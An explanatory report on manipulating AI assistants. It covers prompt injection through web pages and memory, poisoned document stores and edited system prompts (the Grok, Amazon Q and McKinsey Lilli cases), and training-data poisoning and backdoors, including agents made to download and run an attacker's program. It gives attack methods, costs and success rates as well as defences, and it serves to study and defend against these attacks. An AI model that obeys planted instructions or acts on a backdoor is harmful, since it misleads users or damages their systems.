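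The effect on the answer ends with the conversation, but an instruction hidden in a page can also tell the assistant to save something. *Hidden in Memory* tested this attack, which at its most successful worked on GPT-5.5 almost every time. That best result is weak evidence of how often such pages succeed in ordinary use, but it shows that a recent model could not be relied on to ignore instructions in the material it was reading.

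Microsoft (2026) describes two defences its Copilot assistant uses. Prompt filtering looks for known patterns of injected instructions and blocks them. Content separation marks which text came from the user and which from outside, so the model can treat the outside text as material to work on. Microsoft gives no success rates for either defence, but reports that in multiple cases its researchers could no longer reproduce attacks that had worked before. It adds that new techniques keep appearing.

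Both defences are aimed at commands, but ideological material doesn't have to contain any. In Geng and colleagues' reading test, up to 27% of the models' answers changed sides when ordinary political books were included in the input. Perfect separation of commands from other text would therefore stop a pamphlet containing an order to recommend the group, but not one containing only arguments for the group's pension policy. Developers can't just block the second pamphlet, because an assistant that ignored the arguments in documents would be useless for research.

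The economist can reduce the influence of such a pamphlet by asking her question in a fresh conversation before she gives the assistant anything to read, then comparing the answers. She can also word the question neutrally, since a single loaded term considerably changed the answers of some models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested. Neither precaution helps if the software adds the pamphlet to every conversation without her knowledge.

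### Poisoned document stores

That can happen when an institution connects its assistant to a shared collection of files. The software usually cuts the files into short passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which represents its subject matter. It converts the user's question in the same way. It then calculates how similar the question q is to each passage p, often with the formula

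similarity = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

and adds the few highest-scoring passages to the context. Once the group has uploaded its pamphlets, they compete for those places with the institute's own papers.

For the attack to work, the software has to select a passage from the pamphlets and the passage then has to change the answer:

P(changed answer) = P(selected) × P(answer changes, given selection)

Suppose a pamphlet passage is retrieved for 60% of pension questions and changes half of those answers, so that the group has altered 30% of the answers staff get about pensions. How often the passage is retrieved depends largely on what else is in the store. It will probably be retrieved less often from a library with hundreds of good papers on pensions than from one with two. Planted memories in *MemoryDojo* likewise did worse when the assistant already had many harmless ones.

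A side experiment by Geng and colleagues gives some idea of the second probability. They used embeddings to find the sentences in political books that were most similar to each survey question, much as a document store does, and gave the models only those sentences. With conservative books, Grok 4's stated view changed in 90% of cases with the full text and in 77% with only the ten closest sentences. For DeepSeek V3.1, the figures were 17% and 10%. For the more susceptible model, then, a few well-matched sentences had most of the effect of the full text. The test covered only ten survey questions and three conservative books. The researchers also put the sentences into the context themselves, so the test does not show how often an attacker could get them selected.

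Deleting the same sentences from the full text made little consistent difference. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's framing matters more than facts about the question. Removing only the most blatant passages of a pamphlet may therefore not be enough, so whoever cleans up the institute's store should delete the whole file.

The obvious defence is to limit who can add files. The contractor may only need to read the collection, in which case a group with his login couldn't add its pamphlets without some other access, such as a leaked key to the store. The software can also show which passages it used, so that the economist sees a pamphlet listed beneath her summary of pension reform. That only helps if she checks the list and recognises the group's name, which a careful attacker would leave off the file. A cap on passages from any one contributor would stop three hundred pages from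 crowding out everything else, although the group could get round it by uploading under several names.

### Poisoned memory

Companies are already trying to plant entries in the memory of other people's AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request was to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future. Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All of them were real businesses, and free tools had made the buttons easy to add.

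The companies needed only one click from a logged-in user, and no password. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants saved the entry or later favoured the company. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and changed as developers added protections. The report is therefore good evidence that organisations want to influence assistants in this way, but weak evidence that they succeed. The high success rates for planted memories come from laboratory tests such as *Hidden in Memory*.

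A political group could also use this method. In one of Microsoft's hypothetical examples, an assistant has a planted note saying that a certain news outlet is the most reliable. When the user asks for the day's news, the assistant keeps taking its stories and framing from that outlet, and the user believes the overview is balanced. Microsoft also points out that trust in a website may extend to its comment section, where anyone can write.

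A planted note might not have to mention a source. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment, a line describing the user as liberal or conservative was enough to change a model's answers, and the attackers in *Hidden in Memory* planted invented facts about users. A false note that the economist is a committed supporter of the group's cause could therefore slant the answers she gets without containing any argument that she or a filter might notice. This is an inference from separate experiments, and the size of the combined effect is unknown.

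A developer can restrict what the assistant may save. For example, a simple rule could allow it to save only what the user has typed, and nothing from documents or web pages. This would block the injected pages in *Hidden in Memory* if the software reliably tracked where each piece of text came from. It would not block the buttons that Microsoft found, because their text arrives in the user's own input box and looks like the user's message. Asking the user to approve each new entry would cover both cases, but someone who has just requested a summary may approve a harmless-looking line about a trusted source without thinking about it.

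Organisations can also search their email and chat systems for links that open an AI assistant with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" already filled in. Microsoft publishes search queries for this. These find only links containing the specified wording, and a match shows that somebody received or clicked a link but doesn't show that an assistant stored anything.

Copilot and most other assistants let users see and delete their stored memories. Microsoft recommends checking the list regularly, but acknowledges that people may not realise that someone has manipulated their assistant, or know how to check. A false entry can be hard to spot among dozens of genuine preferences. The economist cannot see the contractor's list, so only the contractor can find what the group saved there. Deleting the entry does not change any reports he wrote with the assistant's help in the meantime.

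## What happens when someone changes a chatbot's standing instructions?

A sentence added to the institute's system prompt would reach everyone there at once, whereas a false note in the contractor's memory affects only the contractor. The political group would need an administrator's login, but it would not have to train anything. The change would be quick to make, and an administrator who spotted the sentence could delete it in minutes.

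Companies routinely steer their own chatbots by changing the standing instructions, known as the system prompt. *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, by the programmer Simon Willison, collects examples. OpenAI used written instructions to make ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through a problem instead of solving it for them. In August 2026, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 included a paragraph about the company suspending access to two other Claude models that June. The suspension happened after Opus 5's training data ended, so that paragraph was the model's only source of information about it. Someone who could edit the prompt could just as easily insert a false paragraph, and if it described a recent event, nothing in the model's training would contradict it.

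### Grok on 14 May 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people on the social network X when they tag it in a post. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed its system prompt. Users who asked about baseball, animals or taxes began getting replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) describes a user who wanted to check a report of a baseball pitcher's pay and got an answer that never mentioned baseball.

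Grok's replies were at least partly balanced. It told the baseball fan that the claim was "highly debated", cited reports of high murder rates among farmers, and added that South African courts had called the story imagined. Whoever edited the prompt evidently made Grok raise the topic, but may not have controlled its conclusion. The edit was also clumsy because it changed answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa would not have affected the reply to the baseball fan, and might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

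The replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Late on 15 May, it announced that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invited the public to comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

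VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* points out that xAI did not disclose who made the change, what the new text was or how it got past the review. xAI also did not say outright that an employee was responsible, though its promise about employees implies it. Grok's reply to a user included the claim that "some rogue employee" had done it, but this is not independent evidence, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of its developer's internal investigations and may just be repeating what people have posted.

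### Unauthorised, or approved and badly judged?

A similar episode had occurred in February 2025. Users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, looked at the reasoning it displayed, and found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had worked at OpenAI made the change, thinking it would help, without asking anyone to confirm it. He said Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

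According to Babuschkin, an employee with legitimate access made this change without authorisation. The employee may have meant well, but one person was able to alter what a public chatbot told everyone about the company's owner. In May, someone again changed the prompt without approval, this time by bypassing a review process. xAI has not disclosed that person's motive.

The July episode is harder to classify because there were two changes within a few days. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI deliberately edited Grok's published prompt, telling it to assume that subjective views in the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people's surnames, until xAI temporarily took it offline.

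Many people blamed the weekend's edit, but xAI blamed a code update. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that the update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had accidentally restored a set of old, discarded instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The update was to an "upstream code path", meaning software that runs before the model answers. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, gave members of Congress the same explanation in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider, and said the posts had not come from the underlying model.

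Musk instead said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he said he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, the trained model underneath. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, also doubted that a prompt alone explained the episode, since small prompt changes do not make other companies' models praise Nazism.

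The old instructions may have triggered behaviour that Grok's training had made possible. In that case, Lim was right about the trigger but wrong to rule out the model as a cause. Giving the same instructions to several other models would help settle this, but xAI does not appear to have published such a test.

The weekend's edit was therefore approved, though arguably badly judged. According to xAI, the 7 July update was also an approved release, but nobody had approved the effect it had. Neither change required an intruder or a disobedient employee. Requiring a colleague to approve every edit to the prompt could have stopped the February and May changes, but it would not have stopped old instructions from coming back through other code.

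### Did the extra review and monitoring work?

There is little public evidence about the extra review. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had introduced after May. The company does not appear to have answered publicly. The July update suggests that any new checks did not cover all the software that could give Grok instructions.

The record on monitoring is also discouraging. The replies in May stopped within hours, before xAI had promised a monitoring team. In July, with the team supposedly in place, the faulty update ran for 16 hours, from late evening until mid-afternoon in California, even though a prompt can be reversed in minutes. xAI has not said when its staff first noticed, so the delay might have been in detecting the problem or in deciding how to respond.

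Another failure in August 2026 came from text in users' own profiles, not from the system prompt. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that X users wrote false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination in their profiles, then asked Grok to repeat the text. The replies spread widely before they were deleted. Extra review of the system prompt could not have stopped this. A monitoring team might have, but only by acting before people took screenshots.

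### An outsider's prompt in Amazon's coding assistant

The Grok cases involved people or software inside the company, but in July 2025 an outsider added instructions to Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. Amazon distributes it as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code and keeps the extension's code in a public GitHub repository. Anyone can propose changes there, but only people and programs with the right permissions should be able to make them.

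According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that assembled the extension used an access token, a kind of digital key, with wider permissions than it should have had. The intruder used the token to put malicious code into the repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

Someone who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a proposed change on 13 July and had then received "admin credentials on a silver platter". The claim about credentials fits Amazon's own account of a badly restricted token. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the release to 17 July and reports that the extension had been installed more than 964,000 times, though not all of those installations would have been running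 the affected version.

The planted text instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources as if it were cleaning up the system, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). Amazon said, based on its own inspection, that a syntax error (malformed code) kept it from running or changing anything in customers' systems. If that is right, customers were protected by the intruder's mistake rather than by any of Amazon's checks, since the release had already gone out.

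Amazon replaced the exposed credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. The extension is installed on each programmer's computer, so Amazon had to ask customers to update, including anyone who had made their own version from the same code. The malicious text couldn't run, but it stayed on any machine whose owner ignored the notice. By contrast, xAI can correct Grok's prompt for everyone at once because it runs Grok centrally.

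### Cases in 2026

McKinsey's internal assistant, Lilli, shows how an outsider might alter a chatbot's instructions without changing a release. In February 2026, the security company CodeWall used an AI agent to attack Lilli without a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that 22 of more than 200 entry points did not require authentication. One of these had a flaw that let text sent to it run as a database command. Within two hours, the agent could read and write the whole database, including Lilli's system prompts, which an intruder could have rewritten with a single command.

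CodeWall says it only confirmed the flaws, and McKinsey closed the open entry points by 2 March. The account comes from a company that sells this kind of testing. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish its exact commands, so outsiders cannot fully check its claims. He also reports McKinsey's statement that outside investigators found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. That finding is reassuring about confidentiality, but it does not establish whether anyone had edited a prompt during the more than two years Lilli had been in use.

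Lilli handled over 500,000 requests a month, or about 17,000 a day, so someone who altered all of its prompts could have influenced that many answers in one day. Editing one prompt would have affected fewer, because CodeWall found 95 configurations covering different models. A company can set its database to record every edit, so CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt leaves no log trail is too broad. But a company that hasn't done so may have no way to tell when the wording changed.

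In November 2026, *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) described another case, Haiou, a bundle of files for getting round the restrictions on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The bundle also changes the instructions the agent trusts, so that the agent inserts adverts for another company's AI service. Drimel's employer, Check Point, calls this "prompt adware". The change persists into later work, much as a planted memory does, but it affects only people who install Haiou. Haiou needs no ordinary malware, because the agent carries out instructions written in plain language.

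### What a published prompt can reveal

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders judge changes the company itself has approved. In July 2025, the day before Grok's worst replies, The Verge reported on xAI's published instruction about politically incorrect claims.

Published prompts also let researchers measure the effect of each change. The New York Times gave Grok prompts that xAI had used at different times, through the chatbot's programming interface, and compared its answers to 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes this as effectively recreating older versions of the chatbot. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social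 issues such as abortion. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reproduces the Times's comment that the mixed result exposes possible limits on Musk's ability to alter Grok. The result also means that a prompt's effects need to be tested, because reading the prompt is not a reliable way to predict them.

The method can fail because the published text may not be the text in use. When xAI explained the July episode, it quoted an instruction telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found no such line anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Two days earlier, he had guessed that the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness were the cause, but the instructions that xAI later blamed were not public. The Times's reconstruction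 would have missed them too if it relied on the public files.

Willison attributed the gap to xAI updating its public files by hand, and suggested that the company publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use. That would prevent accidental gaps, but the published prompts would still omit instructions that other software adds later, as the July update apparently did, unless xAI published the complete text that reaches the model.

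xAI has partly kept its promise to publish. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that it regularly released prompts for several versions of Grok. Anthropic published the prompts for Claude's website and apps, though not its descriptions of the tools Claude can use. The institute found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major laboratory that published the prompts for its chat products. He did not say why he left out xAI, so it is unclear whether the company had stopped or he did not count its files.

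Users sometimes try to check a prompt by asking the chatbot to print it. Willison was fairly confident in the copy of the study mode prompt he got this way because several differently worded requests produced the same text. But a model can refuse, leave things out or find another model's prompt in a web search, which Willison thought might explain some of what users got from Grok 4 Heavy.

An institution that writes its own system prompt may still not see all of its assistant's instructions. In August 2025 Willison sent GPT-5 a request through OpenAI's programming interface without telling it the date, and it gave the correct date. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French. OpenAI was evidently adding its own text before his. The economist's institute could publish its own system prompt in full and compare it daily with an approved copy, and still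 miss a change that its supplier, or someone who had broken into the supplier's systems, made to the hidden text.

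## Can outsiders plant behaviour through public training data?

As Anthropic points out, anyone can publish text, even on a personal blog, that might end up in a model's training data. The political group could post its pamphlets online without using anyone else's login. The pamphlets would change a future model only if a developer collected them, they passed the developer's filters, the model learned from them, and the effect survived post-training. Most experiments have tested only one or two of these steps.

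### Expired addresses and Wikipedia snapshots

Until 2023, research on data poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker's material was already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to get it there that depended little on chance.

One attack exploits the way researchers share large collections of captioned images. The makers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites, because the images take up too much space and raise too many copyright and privacy problems to hand out directly. Site owners sometimes let their domain names expire, and whoever buys one can put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections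 with hundreds of millions of images each, for $60. Earlier experiments had shown that about 0.01% was enough for some attacks.

COYO-700M was vulnerable even when it was new. The dataset took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day it was released, an outsider could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten collections and logged the visitors to find out whether anyone would download the altered images. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served only error messages. They tested the effect privately by replacing 1,000 images, only 0.00025% of the collection, in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on the result. The model misidentified the targeted picture in 60% of trials.

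The other method used Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and a snapshot preserves whatever an article said at the moment of copying. Wikipedia's software copied the English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month, in a fixed order and at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach a particular article:

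predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time of copying in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

Most of these predictions were accurate to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues combined them with 18 months of records showing how quickly editors reversed bad edits, and estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits to test this, and their estimate doesn't account for the blocks and limits on editing speed that Wikipedia would impose on anyone who tried. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English edition.

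Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. Six of the collections have since added file fingerprints, which let a downloader reject a swapped image.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe. If an attack requires poisoning 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens, the attacker has to supply 260 million tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

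Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models read about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest of these read more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, read either half or twice as much text per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. Each document contained a passage of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

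They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability a language model gives to the i-th token based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 200 means each token is about as hard to predict as a random pick from 200 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to make the text noticeably broken. The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

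The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens altogether. That was only 0.00016% of what the largest model read.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. The rarity of the trigger probably also helps the poison persist. If a phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, the clean text contains no examples of ordinary writing after it, so training on that text does little to weaken the association.

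In another test, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but the backdoor slowly weakened as training continued on clean text alone.

The figure of 250 makes the result look broader than it is. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and it does little harm beyond annoying the user. The models had also had no post-training. When Souly and colleagues trained the German-switching model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. Those examples targeted the exact behaviour they had planted, which a real developer would not know about. Still, Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training.

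Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training was mixed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion weights. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived, but one meant to make them comply with harmful requests mostly did not.

### Getting a comment into the training data

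Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, but an outsider can't be sure of getting them past the developer's software, which is why Banerjee and Aarne use the phrase "spray and pray". *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds of getting through for someone who posts comments under other people's articles and blog posts. Commenting reaches far more of the web than editing Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text.

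Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in open training collections, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the comments in stored copies of such pages with their own and ran software that extracts plain text from a page. The software kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Next they applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Simple rules on things like length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a program that scores writing quality kept 47.1% of what remained. This left 5.5% of the pages that entered the filters.

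The chance that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the training data is therefore about 0.13%. To get 250 comments in, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013).

Most of those attempts would be trivial, because 96.6% of the pages have no comments and a program could skip them. The attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments, which is 250 / (0.719 × 0.055). But finding places to post them may take longer than the estimate implies, because a separate count by Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comment software accepted posts from people without an account. At that rate, an attacker with no accounts would have to search roughly 820,000 pages to find enough open ones.

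Neither total accounts for moderators and spam filters, which would remove some comments before the archive's software visited the page. Graf and colleagues could not measure this loss because they posted nothing on real websites. They confirmed that automated posting worked on their own installation of WordPress, the software behind most of the comment pages they found. They also used only one set of filters, and a company with stricter ones would admit fewer comments.

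The two studies together do not show that 6,300 comments could plant a backdoor in a large model, because the comments averaged only 37.5 words. At that length, 250 comments contain about 9,400 words, roughly 3% as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Neither study tested whether so little text would be enough.

Gibberish would also be a poor choice for a comment because some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while a planted claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Ordinary opinions are therefore more likely than strange text to reach the model, which helps groups that want to spread their opinions.

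Advertising turned out to be useless for planting text in training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text adverts, because the adverts load only when a visitor opens the page. Even when they opened 10,000 pages in a browser, they found no advertiser's wording in the text a crawler could collect.

### Planted preferences

The group wants a model that favours its pension policy, not one that writes gibberish, and Graf and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to that aim. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text mixed with short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna.

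They then compared the probability each model assigned to a sentence praising the favoured company with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would favour each company about half the time. Next, they put the models through instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to follow requests from examples of good answers. None of those examples contained poison.

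The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the favoured company's score when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Model size (weights) | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
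| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before instruction tuning, the largest poisoned model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. Tuning nearly closed that gap, and generally removed more of the effect from larger models. The reason is unclear, but larger models may learn more from the tuning examples, just as they do from the poison. The effect left in the two largest models is so small that it could be due to chance. When the poison lacked labels marking the question and the answer, as most real comments would, the effect left in the largest model was slightly below zero.

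When poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens, the effect before tuning was 3 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The largest model was trained on 20 times as much text, and therefore 20 times as much poison. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, although the models also differed in size.

Poisoning even 0.001% of the training data takes a lot of comments. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was about 520,000 tokens, or 10,000 comments of average length. The group would have to post around 260,000 comments to get that many into the training data, by Graf and colleagues' estimates. After instruction tuning, the effect would be 2.3 percentage points.

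### Why 250 documents would not plant an opinion

A planted preference has to compete with other training data, whereas a backdoor's rare trigger phrase has no other meaning for the model to learn. A model trained on a few thousand planted comments praising Citroën is also trained on a great many genuine reviews, some by people who prefer Renault, so the planted comments can only shift the balance. On pensions, the group's pamphlets would compete with decades of newspaper articles, government reports and academic papers.

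Instruction tuning during post-training can weaken a planted preference even if no one knows it is there, because the tuning consists of ordinary requests and the preference influences how the model answers them. Tuning is less likely to weaken a backdoor, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in the tuning examples.

The two experiments also measured different things. Souly and colleagues' models wrote gibberish, while Graf and colleagues compared how likely models were to produce sentences the researchers had written. A model that favours Citroën on that test might still give a balanced answer to someone choosing a car.

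For these reasons, the finding about 250 documents is of very little help in estimating how much text the group would need to change a model's answers about pensions. The group would have a better chance with a subject that few other people write about. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily supply a large part of the training text.

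### Planted actions in AI agents

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then put the models through three stages of clean post-training: examples of good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and automatically scored practice at computer tasks. The resulting agents carry out requests by typing commands on the user's computer.

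The planted action was a command to download and run a program from the attacker's website. The attacker could replace that program at any time, and so could use the backdoor for new purposes without further access to the model.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. The rare one was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The ordinary one was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might well occur on Anthropic's computers without an attacker.

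They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the planted command. Others stated the rule as a fact in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. The prose worked much better. With the file-path trigger, the largest agent issued the planted command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of requests when the poison was prose, compared with 3.2% when it was imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the prose as knowledge it can apply in unfamiliar settings, while post-training easily overwrites a memorised pattern of conversation.

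The table gives the results for the prose documents after all the post-training, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Model size (weights) | Requests that set off the command at least once in 32 tries | Average success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
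| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the success rate over 32 tries, because a real agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The last column is a better guide for a user making one request, and a 51% chance of running an attacker's program is still alarming.

The two columns also show that some requests were much more vulnerable than others. If every request had the same chance p of setting off the command on each try, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

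1 − (1 − p)³²

With the rare string and the largest model, p is 0.018 and the formula gives 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a small group of requests. Repeating any other request would gain the attacker little.

Clean post-training barely weakened the strongest backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the largest agent's success rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries. They also scored about as well as clean models on tests of general ability, so these tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

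Larger models were more vulnerable here, whereas in Graf and colleagues' experiment the larger models lost more of their planted preferences. The two results are compatible if post-training mainly affects behaviour that its examples touch on. Those examples would touch on a preference for one carmaker but not on a response to an odd string of punctuation. Souly and colleagues' German backdoor fits this explanation, because it nearly vanished when the examples dealt directly with the planted behaviour. The experiments differed in many other ways, including the form and amount of the poison, so the explanation is still a guess.

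The attack's main weakness is the amount of text it needed, about 500,000 poisoned documents at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Hu and colleagues also ran five tests with 250 documents, across all three model sizes, and the finished agents never issued the planted command. Planting an action that survives post-training evidently takes more poisoned documents than making an unfinished model produce gibberish.

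Hu and colleagues' other tests leave the smallest effective number of poisoned documents unclear. With the rare string, the largest agent had a success rate of 1.4% over 32 tries with 2,500 documents, and 0.8% with 50,000. The difference is probably noise, since more poison should not weaken an attack and each figure comes from a single training run. A model with 1.7 billion weights reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents in a smaller training set. For the far more effective file-path trigger, they tested nothing between 250 and 500,000 documents on the largest model.

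An attacker would have to post more than 12 million web comments to get 500,000 into the training data, if Graf and colleagues' survival rates held. A campaign of that size would be hard to hide. Publishing whole websites might be more efficient, but the estimate for comments doesn't show how many of those pages would pass the filters.

It is also unclear how the attack would scale to a commercial model trained on 100 times as much text. If success depends on the number of documents, 500,000 might still be enough, but if it depends on their share of the training text, the attacker would need 50 million. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number matters rather than the share, but they tested a much simpler behaviour.

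All of this concerns one fixed command, which security software can look for before the agent runs it. Hu and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could plant opinions, or behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program the agent writes. The group could copy their method by publishing many documents that state as fact that experts regard it as the leading authority on pensions. But "pensions" is a common word, so these documents would have to compete with other text, as with any planted preference.

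### Did text on GitHub backdoor DeepSeek R1?

All these experiments used models that researchers had trained for the purpose. According to one claim, an outsider has already planted a backdoor in a widely used model, DeepSeek's R1, by leaving text in public code repositories. The claim seems to originate in *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), an article about planting text in training data. Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of someone known for jailbreaking chatbots, which means getting them to break their own rules.

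Outsiders could plausibly plant behaviour this way, since developers train on public code and the text around it. But a phrase that makes a chatbot break its rules may not have been in its training data. The chatbot may have found the planted text by searching the web while answering, or the phrase may be a jailbreak that would have worked on a model that had never seen it.

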